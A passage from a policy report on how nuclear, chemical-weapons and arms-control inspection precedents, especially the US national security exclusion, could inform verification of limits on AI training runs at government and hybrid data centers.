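Either side can take a dispute about the agreement's meaning to a tribunal whose decisions are binding. In theory, the IAEA could ask the tribunal to rule that a reactor had no direct national security significance. But the tribunal would struggle to overrule a judgment the agreement leaves to the United States.

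Two smaller provisions could be useful in an AI agreement. If the United States considers a facility's design information especially sensitive, IAEA staff can examine it on American premises without taking a copy away. The same arrangement might work for records of training runs. When choosing facilities to inspect, the IAEA must also respect the US government's duty not to discriminate between similar American companies. An AI exemption for federal land could easily cause such discrimination, because a company renting there might escape inspections that its competitors had to accept.

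### The Additional Protocol

After the 1991 Gulf War, Iraq was discovered to have done secret nuclear weapons work, some of it close to facilities the IAEA was inspecting. The IAEA responded in 1997 with a stronger model agreement, the Additional Protocol. Countries that accept it must declare much more about their nuclear industry, and inspectors can ask to visit undeclared locations, generally with at least 24 hours' notice.

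The United States signed its own version of the Additional Protocol in 1998, and it took effect in 2009. The text is nearly identical to the model except for one article on national security, according to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's question-and-answer page, *Additional Protocol*. Article 1.b contains the "national security exclusion", which covers the same kind of activity as the older agreement's exclusion but also protects connected places and information, as the Senate Committee on Foreign Relations explains. The United States need not apply the protocol wherever it decides that doing so would give the IAEA access to any of these.

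The exclusion starts with an activity and extends to the place where it happens and to anything an inspector might learn about it. If the activity is designing a warhead, the excluded location could be the design office and perhaps the buildings around it. The excluded information could include a delivery record in a warehouse a hundred miles away.

According to the Senate committee's report, the government planned to use the exclusion to stop IAEA inspectors from wiping surfaces at current or former nuclear weapons production sites and testing the dust for traces of nuclear material. Such tests can reveal what a plant made decades earlier. The exclusion can therefore apply after production has ended, as long as the information is still sensitive.

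The exemption can also limit measurements taken from a distance. Under the U.S. Code, before the IAEA samples the environment over a wide area, the president must determine that the sampling won't give the agency access to excluded places, activities or information. In an AI agreement, a similar rule could affect a power meter outside a classified hall, since the readings might show when the computers inside were busy.

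### Who decides, and whether they owe reasons

The Senate Committee on Foreign Relations wrote that the United States has "sole discretion" over the exclusion. The department whose secrets are at stake makes the decision. Linton Brooks, who then ran the NNSA, told the Senate in 2004 that the government can use the exclusion "unilaterally, and without explanation", and that the IAEA has no right to challenge it (*Oral Statement by Linton Brooks*). Mark Esper, a Defense Department official, told senators that the United States could deny access "anytime, anyplace", according to Arms Control Today.

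Officials do have to give reasons within their own government. Under the Defense Department's procurement rules, known as DFARS, a program manager who learns that a contractor must report work under the protocol has to either assess whether and how to admit the IAEA or send the department's treaty staff a written justification for excluding it. This process makes officials think about the decision and leaves a record, which the inspectors never see.

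As a middle course, the government can use managed access, which lets inspectors in under agreed limits. Every country with an Additional Protocol can use it to protect safety, commercial secrets and information that would help others build nuclear weapons. Article 1.c lets the United States use it for national security as well, which countries without nuclear weapons cannot do. The committee suggests managed access where civilian and secret work share a site, which is also the usual problem with hybrid data centers.

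The agreed measures include removing papers, covering equipment, logging off computers and, in exceptional cases, letting only individual inspectors into certain areas. Nuclear inspectors can do most of their job with the computers covered and switched off, because the uranium they check is kept elsewhere, but AI inspectors would need to examine the computers themselves. An AI agreement would therefore need its own list of measures, perhaps one that let inspectors count the servers and read their serial numbers with the screens off.

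### How the Senate and the departments applied it

The Senate approved the protocol in March 2004, after the Foreign Relations Committee had backed it 19–0, according to the Arms Control Association. The Senate's binding conditions required the president to certify, before completing ratification, that regulations on the exclusion would be in force within 180 days of its completion.

Article 1.b of the protocol lets the government exclude sites, but Congress made exclusion mandatory for some of them. Under the U.S. Code's *Protection of National Security Information and Activities*, no current or former Defense or Energy Department site "of direct national security significance" may be declared to the IAEA or inspected under the protocol. Officials still judge which sites have that significance, but once they decide that a site does, they cannot admit inspectors under the protocol, even voluntarily.

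A separate rule, which Congress placed in title 10 in December 2025, covers any IAEA inspection of a nuclear weapons laboratory or production plant. The U.S. Code's *Safeguards and Security Matters* requires the Energy Secretary to first certify to Congress that the inspection will reveal no Restricted Data, a legal category that includes weapon designs. The rule therefore combines two triggers, since it applies only to certain sites and whether inspectors get in depends on what information they would see there. Neither law mentions AI inspectors, but Congress could easily use them as templates.

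The Energy Department planned to apply the exclusion mainly by leaving things out of its declarations. Brooks told the Senate that the department would not declare an activity if it could not give access to it "for whatever reason". He expected the department to declare a few hundred items, mostly civilian research, manufacturing and exports. Before declaring anything, the department would assess what inspectors might learn at each site, at an estimated cost of up to $220,000 each, and the Defense Department would then review the list.

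This method makes the exclusion almost invisible. Most of the IAEA's access rights cover only declared locations, so if the department doesn't declare a site, inspectors usually have no basis for requesting access and the government doesn't have to refuse. The IAEA can ask to take samples at an undeclared site, and the government would then have to refuse openly if it wanted to keep inspectors out. But nobody outside the government can count the exclusions. In an AI agreement that limits training, that would be a serious problem because other countries would not know how much computing power was exempt.

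The Defense Department's rules are broader still. Its internal instruction, *Application of the National Security Exclusion to the Agreements* (2019), covers any space or land that the department has ever owned, leased, funded or used, if the place is associated with national security or homeland defense. The instruction counts supply, infrastructure and personnel as security activities, so an official could include almost any place on a working base.

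The instruction also lets the department exclude a nearby facility, even a privately owned one, if visiting it could give the IAEA access to a military site. An AI rule with the same wording could exempt a data center across the road from a base.

The instruction requires officials to exclude a facility when they are unsure. This applies if they lack essential information about it, or if a disagreement within the government outlasts the treaty's deadline for admitting inspectors. Notice can be as short as 24 hours, so that could happen fairly often. The rule is a reasonable way to protect secrets, since the department can lift an exclusion later but can't undo a disclosure. It also means that a site can be exempt before anyone has found a secret there.

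### Purpose tests in AI law

The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, bases its exemption much more strictly on a system's purpose. The Act regulates AI products and their use, but Article 2(3) exempts AI systems to the extent that they are sold or used "exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes". The exemption applies regardless of the type of organization, so it covers a private contractor's military system but not an army's civilian system.

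Whether the exemption applies depends on the word "exclusively". According to Recital 24, part of the Act's explanatory introduction, if a company sells the same system to an army and to hospitals, the system falls under the Act and the company must comply. The army's own use stays exempt. If the company builds a system only for the army and a hospital later adopts it, the hospital must make sure the system complies.

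For inspectors, the European test has nearly the opposite effect of the American nuclear exclusion, under which a little secret work can keep them out of the facility around it. If an agreement on data centers copied the European test, inspectors could gain access to a facility because it does some civilian work, even if only a little.

How much inspectors could see would depend on whether the agreement applied the test to buildings, halls or individual jobs. At Juniper Flat, testing the whole building would exempt nothing, because most of the work is commercial. Testing each hall would also exempt nothing, because the weapons laboratory runs climate models in its hall for part of the year. Testing each job would exempt only the weapons simulations. Governments would soon adapt; the laboratory, for example, could move its climate research elsewhere so that its hall passed the test.

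The AI Act also has a wider exemption, which does not include the word "exclusively". Under this part of Article 2(3), the Act does not affect member states' powers over national security. But in 2020, in a case about telephone and internet records, the EU's Court of Justice ruled that a national security aim does not by itself free a government from EU law. European governments may therefore have to defend an exemption in court, whereas Brooks told the Senate that the IAEA could not challenge the exclusion in the Additional Protocol.

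The Council of Europe, a human rights organization with more members than the EU, opened its AI convention for signature in September 2024, and the United States signed it that month. Two of the three exemptions in Article 3 concern defense and national security. The convention does not cover matters of national defense at all. A country also does not have to apply it to AI activities "related to the protection of its national security interests", on the understanding that it still respects international law and its democratic institutions.

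The convention's "related to" is a much weaker test than the AI Act's "exclusively". Suppose a company trains one model for both the public and an intelligence agency. The AI Act would still apply because the model has a civilian use. Under the convention, a government could argue that the whole training run was related to national security, and there is no clear rule on mixed use to prevent that argument.

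Neither law gives foreign inspectors a right to enter data centers, so nobody has had to apply these words to a data center inspection. "Exclusively" would probably be hard to apply to shared chips, whose users can change from hour to hour.

### Could an equal agreement copy the nuclear exclusion?

Other countries accepted the American nuclear exclusion because they lost very little by it. The Non-Proliferation Treaty lets the United States have nuclear weapons, so inspectors in America are not looking for a forbidden weapons program. The Senate committee acknowledged that there was little for the IAEA to discover. In the law that put the protocol into effect (codified in the U.S. Code), Congress called American participation "completely voluntary". The United States took part to set an example and to share the burden of inspections.

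Countries without nuclear weapons do not get the exclusion, as Brooks stressed to the Senate. If Iran could exempt any place it considered important to its security, IAEA inspections there would be almost worthless, because Iran could keep inspectors out of any building it used for a weapons program.

Under an agreement that limited AI training for everyone, the United States and China would both be in Iran's position. Each would be promising to limit training on its own territory and would want proof that the other was complying. If the United States asked for sole discretion over inspectors' access to federal sites, it would have to offer China the same, and could then hardly object if China's largest data centers turned out to be on military land.

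Still, countries do sign treaties with equal terms for all parties that leave national security to each party's judgment. Under Article XXI of the main treaty on trade in goods, a country can withhold information if it "considers" that revealing it would harm its essential security interests (GATT, *Article XXI Security Exceptions*). It can also take certain actions it considers necessary to protect those interests. In 2025 the United States proposed a broader clause for a treaty on plastic pollution, which would have let any party take whatever measures it considered necessary for national security.

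Trade rules can survive a national security exemption because other countries notice a tariff and can retaliate. Governments still disagree about how much the exemption covers. In a dispute between Ukraine and Russia, a World Trade Organization panel ruled in 2019 that it could check whether a real emergency existed, while the United States maintains that each country judges for itself. With AI, other countries might never learn of a forbidden training run at a site closed to inspectors, and one large site would be enough to carry it out.

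An AI agreement could instead copy the unequal structure of the nuclear treaty. It might recognize the United States and China as frontier AI states, allow both to train without limit, and inspect everyone else. A broad American exclusion would then do little harm to verification. But the agreement would not restrain the two countries most likely to train the most powerful models, and other countries would have less reason to join.

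The Chemical Weapons Convention, which binds its parties equally, relies on managed access and has no exclusion like Article 1.b. Even under the Additional Protocol, a country that cannot let inspectors into some kinds of location must make "every reasonable effort" to satisfy the IAEA by other means. An AI agreement could make this a firm duty. A government could then close a hall to inspectors but would still have to show that nobody inside was breaking the limit.

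The parties could also give each government a fixed allowance of exempt computing. An allowance equivalent to 8,000 H100 chips, which would draw about 10 MW, would cover a machine like Lux. At the efficiency assumed earlier, a secret training run of 10^26 FLOP would take about a year on that many chips. The allowance would not cover Solstice, which is planned at 200 MW, so the United States would have to open some of Solstice's work to inspectors or negotiate a larger allowance, which China would also get. The parties would have to set the allowance in computing capacity rather than power, since newer chips do more with each megawatt, and they would still need a way to check that neither government had exceeded it.

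## Inspections already carried out on military and nuclear weapons land

Foreign inspectors have worked on American nuclear and military land for decades, including at several places where the government now offers land for data centers. Nuclear inspectors have been to Portsmouth and Savannah River, and chemical weapons inspectors spent years at three of the nine Army sites in the November 2026 offer. Russian inspectors checked the destruction of bombers at Davis-Monthan. The United States agreed to these inspections because it wanted to prove something or to get the same access abroad.

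### Uranium at Portsmouth

Between December 1997 and October 1998, the IAEA checked that the Portsmouth plant was diluting highly enriched uranium, which can be used in nuclear weapons, until it was useful only as reactor fuel. The US government proposed the checks, and the Department of Energy's *International Agency Inspects U.S. Uranium Facility; Marks Nuclear Nonproliferation Milestone* (1997) presented them as proof that outsiders could verify American operations.

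The inspectors had to establish how much uranium left its storage cylinders and whether all of it reached the pipe where the plant mixed it with low-enriched uranium. *The “Mailbox” Computer System for the IAEA Verification Experiment on HEU Downblending* (Aronson and Gordon, 2000) describes their method. Whenever workers connected or disconnected a cylinder, a manager recorded its number, its weight and the time on a floppy disk and loaded the data into a computer called the "Mailbox". The IAEA had sealed the computer in a metal case and controlled the keyboard port, so the plant's staff could add records but not change existing ones.

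Inspectors then arrived at short notice, at any hour of any day, and compared the records with the cylinders. The plant expected to let them in within about an hour during the working day and three hours at other times. It had also agreed to leave each cylinder connected for a set period so that inspectors could check it. Between visits, scales logged the cylinders' weights, two cameras watched all nine feeding points, and seals on 30 valves kept the uranium from flowing anywhere else.

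Most of the pipe to the mixing point, about 240 meters long, ran inside heated enclosures, so the inspectors looked at only five randomly chosen spots on each visit and checked the rest with pressure and flow tests. Their radiation detector did not work on the hot pipes, so they sent uranium samples to Vienna instead. These limits came from the plant's design, not from secrecy. But the inspectors also could not tell where the uranium had come from, as Arms Control Today pointed out, so they could not confirm that any of it had been in a warhead.

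The inspectors also arrived late. The United States had offered 13.2 metric tons for inspection in 1996, but the plant had diluted all but 3.7 tons by the time inspections began.

Portsmouth was already something of a hybrid site. The Energy Department owned the plant, USEC operated it while the government was preparing to sell the company, and a Lockheed Martin subsidiary ran it day to day. Foreign inspectors still came in at night. The IAEA had tried the same method in 1993 at a commercial fuel factory in South Carolina, making eight unannounced visits in six months.

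### Plutonium at Savannah River

The K-Area at Savannah River has a longer record of inspections. Its reactor made plutonium and tritium for weapons until 1988, and the Energy Department later converted the building to store plutonium the military no longer needed. *How To Maintain Effective IAEA Safeguards While Reducing Facility Impact* (Hasty, Butler and colleagues, 2020) reports that by 2020, IAEA inspectors had been visiting for almost twenty years and 2.8 metric tons of plutonium there were under IAEA safeguards.

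Inspectors never needed to open a container. *Proposed Verification Regime for the K-Area Material Storage Facility* (Puckett, Nicholas and colleagues, 1999) set out a plan before the first shipments. The plutonium would stay in welded cans inside shipping drums, which the building's safety rules forbade opening, and instruments would measure the neutrons and gamma rays coming through the container walls. Measuring from outside is less precise, but it can still show roughly how much plutonium a drum holds and of what type. The plan also called for each instrument to have two identical outputs, one for the department and one for the IAEA, so that each could analyze the data with its own equipment.

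The IAEA measured about a dozen drums a year and relied on more than 250 electronic seals to show that nobody had touched the others. Staff replaced 73 seals in a year because of faults or weak batteries, which often meant moving stacks of drums and being exposed to radiation. Work also had to stop in parts of the building while inspectors were inside. Hasty and colleagues therefore proposed cutting the yearly sample to four drums and developing equipment that would let the IAEA take its measurements from outside the protected area.

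A data center operator would have similar complaints, since every hour a large cluster sits idle for an inspection is expensive. The K-Area staff's answer was to make the inspections cheaper, and they expected the IAEA could still do its job.

It is unclear whether the IAEA still visits. In 2024 the Energy Department was negotiating with the agency over how to track plutonium that Savannah River dilutes and sends to an underground dump in New Mexico (Allender, Maxted and Gardner, *Declarations, Verification, and Disposition Tracking*, 2024). A year later, President Trump ordered a halt to the disposal program except where the department has legal obligations to South Carolina (Exchange Monitor, *Morning Briefing*, 2025). Congress's December 2025 rule on IAEA visits to weapons plants could be another obstacle.

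At both sites, the United States chose what to show inspectors, and it picked material it no longer wanted. These inspections are good evidence that inspectors can work safely on weapons land, but weak evidence that the government would open something it still values to inspection.

### Russian inspectors at American bases

The strategic arms treaties with Moscow are a better test, because they let officers of a rival power into bases with working nuclear weapons. In May 2009, for example, a ten-person Russian-led team inspected the bombers and weapons storage at Dyess Air Force Base in Texas to check that the base had no air-launched cruise missiles (Air Combat Command's *Russians visit Dyess as part of START Treaty* (2009)).

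New START, which took effect in February 2011, allowed the United States and Russia 18 inspections each per year. Up to ten could be at bases for deployed missiles, submarines and bombers. The other eight were for places such as storage sites and weapons dismantling yards. By October of the second year, the Americans had made 14 inspections and the Russians 12, according to a State Department tally, *New START Treaty Inspection Activities Treaty Year Two*.

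A visit to a missile base went roughly as follows. A team of up to ten landed at an agreed airport and had four hours to name the base it wanted to see. The host then had one hour to stop missiles, or anything large enough to hide one, from leaving the base, and 24 hours to get the team there. On arrival, an escort gave the team a list of the missiles at the base and the number of warheads on each. The team leader picked one missile, and the inspectors counted its warheads. They could also read the serial numbers on the missiles.

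If too many of the weapons were away, the team could go to a different base or fly home without using up one of its inspections. This kept the host from emptying a base before showing it to inspectors.

The host could hide a great deal from inspectors. It could cover each warhead, so that inspectors could count the warheads but not see what they looked like. Inspectors could not take photographs, but they could ask the host to photograph something in dispute. They could speak to the base's staff only through escorts, and could publish what they learned only with both governments' consent. At air bases, the treaty let them choose three bombers, with 15 minutes to inspect each, and limited the whole inspection to 30 hours, according to Barksdale Air Force Base's *New START mock inspection* (2010).

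The bases were able to handle the inspections. *New START Comes to Minot*, in Air & Space Forces Magazine, reports that Minot Air Force Base in North Dakota received its first ten Russian inspectors under the New START treaty with 24 hours' notice, while it was still recovering from a flood.

At Davis-Monthan in Arizona, one of the five bases in the Air Force's first data center offer, much of the checking was done by satellite. Under the first START treaty, the Air Force destroyed 365 B-52 bombers there by dropping a 13,000-pound blade on them from a crane. It left the pieces outside for three months so that Russian satellites could see them (Kirtland Air Force Base, *This week in nuclear history*). Under New START, workers at 309 AMARG, the base's aircraft storage yard, instead sawed off the tail and set it at an angle of about 30 degrees so that the cut was visible from above. After 60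 days, the aircraft came off the list of bombers open to inspection (309 AMARG newsletter, *AMARG eliminates first B-52G bomber under new arms treaty*, 2011). The yard began cutting up the 39th and last B-52G in December 2013.

The United States and Russia paused New START inspections in March 2020 because of the pandemic and never resumed them. They extended the treaty in February 2021 for five years, the only extension it allowed, but Russia suspended its participation in 2023. The treaty expired on February 5, 2026, with no replacement. The Federation of American Scientists' *The Aftermath* warned that each side would now plan for the worst because it could see less of what the other was doing.

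An AI agreement could fail in the same way. Governments might write good inspection rules, use them for nine years and then lose them in an unrelated dispute. Losing inspections would also be harder to manage than it was with missiles, because satellites can show silos and bombers without inspectors but would reveal less about what a data center is doing.

### Chemical weapons inspectors and military sites

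The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, does not exempt military sites. The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) regularly inspects declared military and industrial sites and can carry out "challenge inspections" on request, according to WFUNA's *WIMUNNY26 OPCW Study Guide* (2025).

American bases have a lot of experience with regular inspections. The Army stored chemical weapons at Pine Bluff in Arkansas, Blue Grass in Kentucky and the former southern part of the Tooele depot in Utah. Foreign inspectors from the OPCW worked on site and watched the Army destroy the weapons, until the last American munition was gone in July 2023. The Army's November offer to data center developers includes all three places.

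The OPCW also visits bases to examine undeclared items. In January 2026 its staff spent three days at a Syrian military base that had items that might count as chemical weapons. The two sides had postponed the visit in 2025 because it was not safe, and it went ahead once Syria had sent the information needed for a safe trip (OPCW, 2026). Syria's government cooperated in arranging this visit, whereas a challenge inspection is meant for a government that may not want to cooperate.

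### How a challenge inspection works

Any member country that suspects a violation can ask the OPCW to inspect any place, declared or not, in another member country. The OPCW's 41-member Executive Council can stop the inspection within 12 hours, but only if three quarters of its members vote that the request is frivolous, abusive or clearly outside the convention. The accused country cannot take part in that vote, and the convention gives it no right to refuse the inspection.

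The convention then sets this timetable, counted from the team's arrival in the country:

| Time | What happens |
|---|---|
| At least 12 hours before arrival | The OPCW tells the host government which site the team will inspect |
| Within 12 hours after arrival | The host starts recording every vehicle that leaves the site |
| Within 24 hours | A host that dislikes the requested boundary proposes a different one, normally larger |
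| Within 36 hours | The host brings the team to the boundary, where it can watch the exits |
| Within 108 hours | The host lets the team inside |
| Up to 84 hours after that | The team inspects, unless both sides agree on more time |

The two sides can argue over the boundary at the site for up to three days. If they still disagree, the host's version becomes final, but the host must give some access to the area the accuser originally named. Meanwhile, inspectors can check vehicles leaving the site, though they cannot search people or private cars.

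Inside, the two sides negotiate over each building under the rules of managed access. The host can cover equipment and log off computers, much as under the Additional Protocol, and can limit chemical tests to showing whether banned substances are present. If a site has many sensitive rooms, the host can ask the inspectors to pick a certain number at random. The host doesn't know in advance which rooms they will pick, so hiding anything in any of them is risky, but most of its secrets stay protected.

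The host can use these measures to protect national security, but not to conceal a violation. If it keeps inspectors out of a room, it must make every reasonable effort to resolve their suspicion another way. This is the main difference from the American nuclear exclusion, which lets the government simply exclude a place.

No country appears ever to have requested a challenge inspection under the Chemical Weapons Convention. The United States has publicly accused Russia and Iran of violating the convention without asking for one. An inspection that found nothing would embarrass the accuser, and the accused might request one in return. OPCW staff have practiced the procedure in exercises, but nobody knows how it would go at a real base with a hostile commander. Challenge inspections therefore don't show that managed access works in a serious dispute. The regular inspections and those under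 New START are much better evidence, because they took place hundreds of times.

### The president's power to refuse

The 1998 law that put the convention into effect lets the president refuse an inspection of any facility in the United States after determining that the inspection may threaten national security interests. The law does not require the president to try managed access first or to offer the OPCW another way of resolving the question.

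The objection is that the convention does not provide for this power to refuse. A president who used it to block a challenge inspection would break the treaty, even though American law allowed it. If every member gave its leader the same power, any country could refuse a challenge inspection, and those with something to hide would be the most likely to do so. The United States would have little basis to object if Russia or China adopted the wording of the American law.

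One argument for the law is that a president might face a request designed to expose a secret unrelated to chemical weapons, at a site where covers and random selection were not enough to protect it. No president appears to have used the power, so the law has done more damage to the principle than to any inspection. A refusal would also be public, so other governments would know which site the president had closed and could draw their own conclusions, whereas they cannot count the places that the United States leaves out of its nuclear declarations.

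But an AI agreement could not rely on embarrassment alone to deter refusals. A government might well accept brief bad press in return for a secret model that put it ahead of its rivals. If Congress insisted on a power to refuse inspections, the agreement could penalize its use, for example by letting other parties assume that every chip at the closed site was being used for a forbidden training run.

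Private owners can also refuse consent to a challenge inspection, in which case the government must get a criminal search warrant, which requires probable cause. An accusation from a foreign intelligence service might not persuade an American judge, or the service might not want to reveal its sources. For AI inspections, a lease in which the company consents in advance would avoid this problem. The Senate also insisted that no chemical samples leave the country for analysis. It would probably want the same rule for records of training runs. Inspectors could accept that rule if they had their own computers at an American site.

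### From warheads to chips

The counting methods carry over fairly well. Chips and servers have serial numbers, as missiles do, and inspectors could put seals on racks or on the doors of an unused hall. They could not count everything, though. The full Portsmouth campus could hold about 6 million H100 chips, or 750,000 servers with eight chips each. If ten inspectors each read one serial number every ten seconds, without a break, for the 30 hours that New START allowed at an air base, they would get through

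10 × 30 × 360 = 108,000 servers,

about a seventh of the total. They would have to take a random sample, as the IAEA does in K-Area.

Random sampling works well even at this scale. If a fraction *p* of a very large stock is wrong, the chance that *n* random checks all miss it is (1 − *p*)^*n*. With 3% of the stock wrong, about 150 checks reduce that chance to 1%. On the Portsmouth campus, 3% of the chips would be 180,000, enough to finish a 10^26 FLOP training run in about 16 days. Inspectors who checked 150 random servers during those 16 days would almost certainly find one taking part in the run.

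Inspectors might not be able to tell what an AI server is doing, because it looks the same from outside whether it is training a model or answering questions. Weapons material and bombers are easier to check, since a drum of plutonium gives off neutrons and a B-52 without a tail will never fly again. The K-Area inspectors can also build on checks from earlier years because a sealed drum does not change. A server can switch tasks within minutes, so a clean inspection would not show what it did afterward.

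AI inspectors would also need to get in faster than chemical inspectors do. Chemical inspectors can wait outside for days because nerve agents and their breakdown products are hard to scrub out of pipes and walls. Under the chemical timetable, a data center operator could have five days between hearing about an inspection and letting the inspectors in. The Portsmouth campus could complete a 10^26 FLOP run in that time even at a tenth of the usual efficiency, and deleting the evidence would take much less time. The rule about watching the exits would not help much, since a finished model can be sent over a cable or carried out on a drive in somebody's pocket. The one-hour freeze in New START is closer to what AI inspectors would need, but an operator could still erase a log in an hour.

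The most useful precedent is the "Mailbox" at Portsmouth, because the plant's staff had to commit to their records before they knew whether anyone would check them. A data center could send a record of each large job to a sealed computer as the job started, and inspectors arriving later would compare those records with the machines. Inspectors at Portsmouth could weigh a cylinder again, but a finished computation leaves nothing physical to measure. The data center's operator would therefore also have to keep some of the files from each job for an agreed time, much as the plant kept its cylinders connected.

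The secrecy problem is worst for those files and records. The cylinder records at Portsmouth contained numbers, weights and times, which were of little use to anyone else. In a job record from a shared cluster, one line might show how OpenAI trains its models and the next might show which Army office was using the chips. OpenAI would want to hide its training methods from competitors, and the Army would want to hide its use of the chips from foreign governments. Inspectors would need to see enough of both to be sure that neither job was a forbidden training run. Warheads can stay covered during an inspection because inspectors only need to count them, but checking a training run requires knowing something about the work itself.

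## How proposed AI agreements would treat government computing

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that wants governments to halt the development of superhuman AI, has published a full draft agreement that includes inspections. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes a coalition led by the United States and China. The agreement would ban training runs above 10^24 FLOP and require approval for runs between 10^22 and 10^24. These limits are far below the 10^26 FLOP of the earlier examples. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model from late 2024, took about 3 × 10^24 FLOP to train, which is above the proposed limit.

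### MIRI's draft agreement

Governments would have to obey the limits on training runs themselves. In Article IV, each country agrees "to not conduct training runs above these thresholds" and to stop companies from doing so. Any cluster with more computing power than 16 H100 chips, whoever owned it, would have to be at a declared site under continuous monitoring.

The draft has no equivalent to the American nuclear exclusion. Its closest provision, Article VII(5), would have the coalition's technical body adapt its checks to each cluster, considering how likely the cluster was to run AI and its "sensitivity as relevant to national security". Sensitive sites might have more automated checks and "less extensive physical access for foreign inspectors".

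In their notes, Scher and colleagues write that "intelligence agencies or militaries may not want any monitoring of their data centers". They say the coalition would still have to verify that no dangerous AI work was happening at these sites. They add that treating these sites differently could hurt the agreement if countries thought it unfair.

The draft's example is a government data center whose work has nothing to do with AI. A hybrid site is harder, because its many AI chips are a reason for close inspection while its secret work is a reason for lighter access. The draft has no rule for which takes priority.

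Another clause calls for countries to "avoid co-locating AI chips with non-ancillary non-AI computer hardware". This would keep different kinds of machines apart, but a chatbot company and a weapons laboratory could still share the same AI chips. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024), an earlier MIRI report, lists keeping AI data centers away from sensitive military facilities among the measures governments could agree on. The Army's plans for Fort Bliss and Dugway would instead put data centers at military sites.

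A weapons laboratory would probably object most to the approval process. Before any training run above 10^22 FLOP, the country would have to give the technical body's staff supervised access to all the training code and data. American and Chinese inspectors at the site would then have to approve the run in writing. The inspectors could not take any data away, but a laboratory training a model on warhead designs would be very unlikely to let foreign officials see those designs under any conditions. It would have to keep its models very small or persuade the coalition to exempt it.

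Under Article VII, chips "must be powered off" if the technical body cannot get enough assurance about them. A government that closed a hall to all checks would therefore, on paper, lose the use of the chips inside. But the United States and China would each have a veto over the technical body's decisions, so either could presumably block an order to switch off its own hall.

Challenge inspections have a similar weakness. Every member of the coalition's executive council would have to consent, and the council would start with only the United States and China. Either could therefore block an inspection on its own territory, whereas a country accused under the Chemical Weapons Convention has no vote. After approval, the host would still have 24 hours to let the inspectors in.

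A country that still suspected cheating could take what the draft calls "Protective Actions", which include military attacks on AI hardware as a last resort. Scher and colleagues ask the other parties not to treat a measured attack as a provocation. Any government would find that hard to accept, especially if the chips were on one of its military bases.

### RAND, Oxford and the official talks

In *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, a working paper led by researchers at the think tank RAND, Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) assume that the party under inspection may be a government determined to cheat. They treat secrecy as an engineering problem and want inspection methods that protect state secrets as well as company secrets, so that secrecy is not a reason to keep inspectors out. They think governments might want to verify, among other rules, a limit on frontier models "specialized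 for military purposes".

*Verification for International AI Governance* (Harack, Trager and colleagues, 2025), a large study from the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, analyzes several possible agreements and ways to verify them. It makes pessimistic assumptions about technology and politics, according to IAPS, a think tank whose staff contributed to the study. Such pessimism seems right for government sites, where the party under inspection may also control the guards and the network.

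Official talks are at a much earlier stage. In September 2026 the United States and China agreed to set up a channel for handling AI incidents (ABC News, *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel*, 2026). They also started a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI, with the next exchange due by November (Stan, *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel*, 2026). In late November, Presidents Trump and Xi agreed in Shenzhen that humans should stay in charge of major military decisions involving AI, but neither side explained how this would work (Udinmwen, *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, 2026).

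None of this commits either country to limit training or admit inspectors. The promise about military decisions would also be hard to check at a data center, because it concerns how commanders use a trained model.

Scher and colleagues outline a staged path to their agreement, beginning with a joint declaration by the two heads of state, followed by secure channels between officials. The two countries would test ways to verify chip use only in the third stage. The 2026 talks have covered some of the easier steps in the first two stages.

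### Checking use without reading secrets

An inspector at a government data center needs to know only whether the chips were used for a forbidden training run, not what the scientists are working on. Researchers have proposed several ways to check this, but most are not ready.

Counting chips, with cameras to show whether anyone moves them, is the most mature verification method. In 2024, Scher and Thiergart estimated that a registry of chips and their locations would take less than a year to set up. Sales records would help, even for classified programs, which Scher and colleagues expect bought most of their chips through traceable channels.

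A chip could also help prove its location by answering signals from servers around the world, because the delay in each reply limits how far the chip can be from that server. But anyone who extracted the chip's secret key could make another machine answer in its place. As of 2025, Scher and colleagues knew of no significant progress and expected secure on-chip controls to take another two to five years.

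Power readings reveal more about use. Every operation takes energy, so readings from a meter that the operator cannot tamper with show the maximum amount of computing that could have taken place. *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?* (2026) derives a formula for the maximum amount of hidden computing that a given power record allows.

The pattern of the current can also reveal the type of work. *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance* (2026) describes a test with a probe on the power supply of a single Nvidia H200 chip. Using five-second recordings, a detector could distinguish training from inference and from non-AI work with 97% accuracy, even for models it had not been trained on. The experimenters then disguised training as inference in four different ways. An improved detector, tested on each disguise without having been trained on it, caught at least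 99% of the attempts for three of the disguises but missed the fourth more often.

Using a current probe is promising for classified halls because the probe does not read files. However, attackers have used very fast power measurements to recover encryption keys. The test's probe took ten million readings a second, but most of the useful signal was below 20,000 cycles per second, so a laboratory might be able to insist on a much slower probe.

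Testing a single chip on a bench is very different from monitoring tens of thousands in a guarded building. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (April 2026) warned that power monitoring alone cannot distinguish AI training from other heavy computing, such as climate or molecular simulations. Weapons laboratories run many simulations. The later H200 test suggests that a probe on each chip can do better, but the warning probably still holds for a meter on a whole site. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (2026) studies the whole-site problem using simulated data because real measurements were not available.

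Inspectors could also monitor the network. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes using a recorder at the edge of a cluster to show that the cluster did no undeclared work. The recorder would turn all traffic in and out into "hashes", short fingerprints that change if the data changes but do not reveal its contents. If inspectors later asked about some of the traffic, the operator would have to show that the declared jobs accounted for it. Tapping the traffic between individual chips would reveal much more, but Baker and colleagues say some of the hardware around the chips would need redesigning first.

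Inspectors can check a declared training run directly by repeating part of it. The operator saves copies of the model at intervals during training. Inspectors choose one interval at random, and a separate computer starts from the copy saved at the beginning of that interval and tries to reproduce the copy saved at the end. If the results do not match, the record is probably false. Shavit (2023) proposed a version of this method in *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?*, one of the first papers on verifying limits on training.

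Both governments would have to trust the separate computer. It would take in large amounts of secret data but send out only a short answer, such as "pass" or "fail". Nobody appears to have built one for this purpose, and in 2024 Scher and Thiergart estimated that doing so would take one to six years. A weapons laboratory might refuse to use it however well it worked, because the laboratory would have to load classified code into a machine that Chinese engineers had examined.

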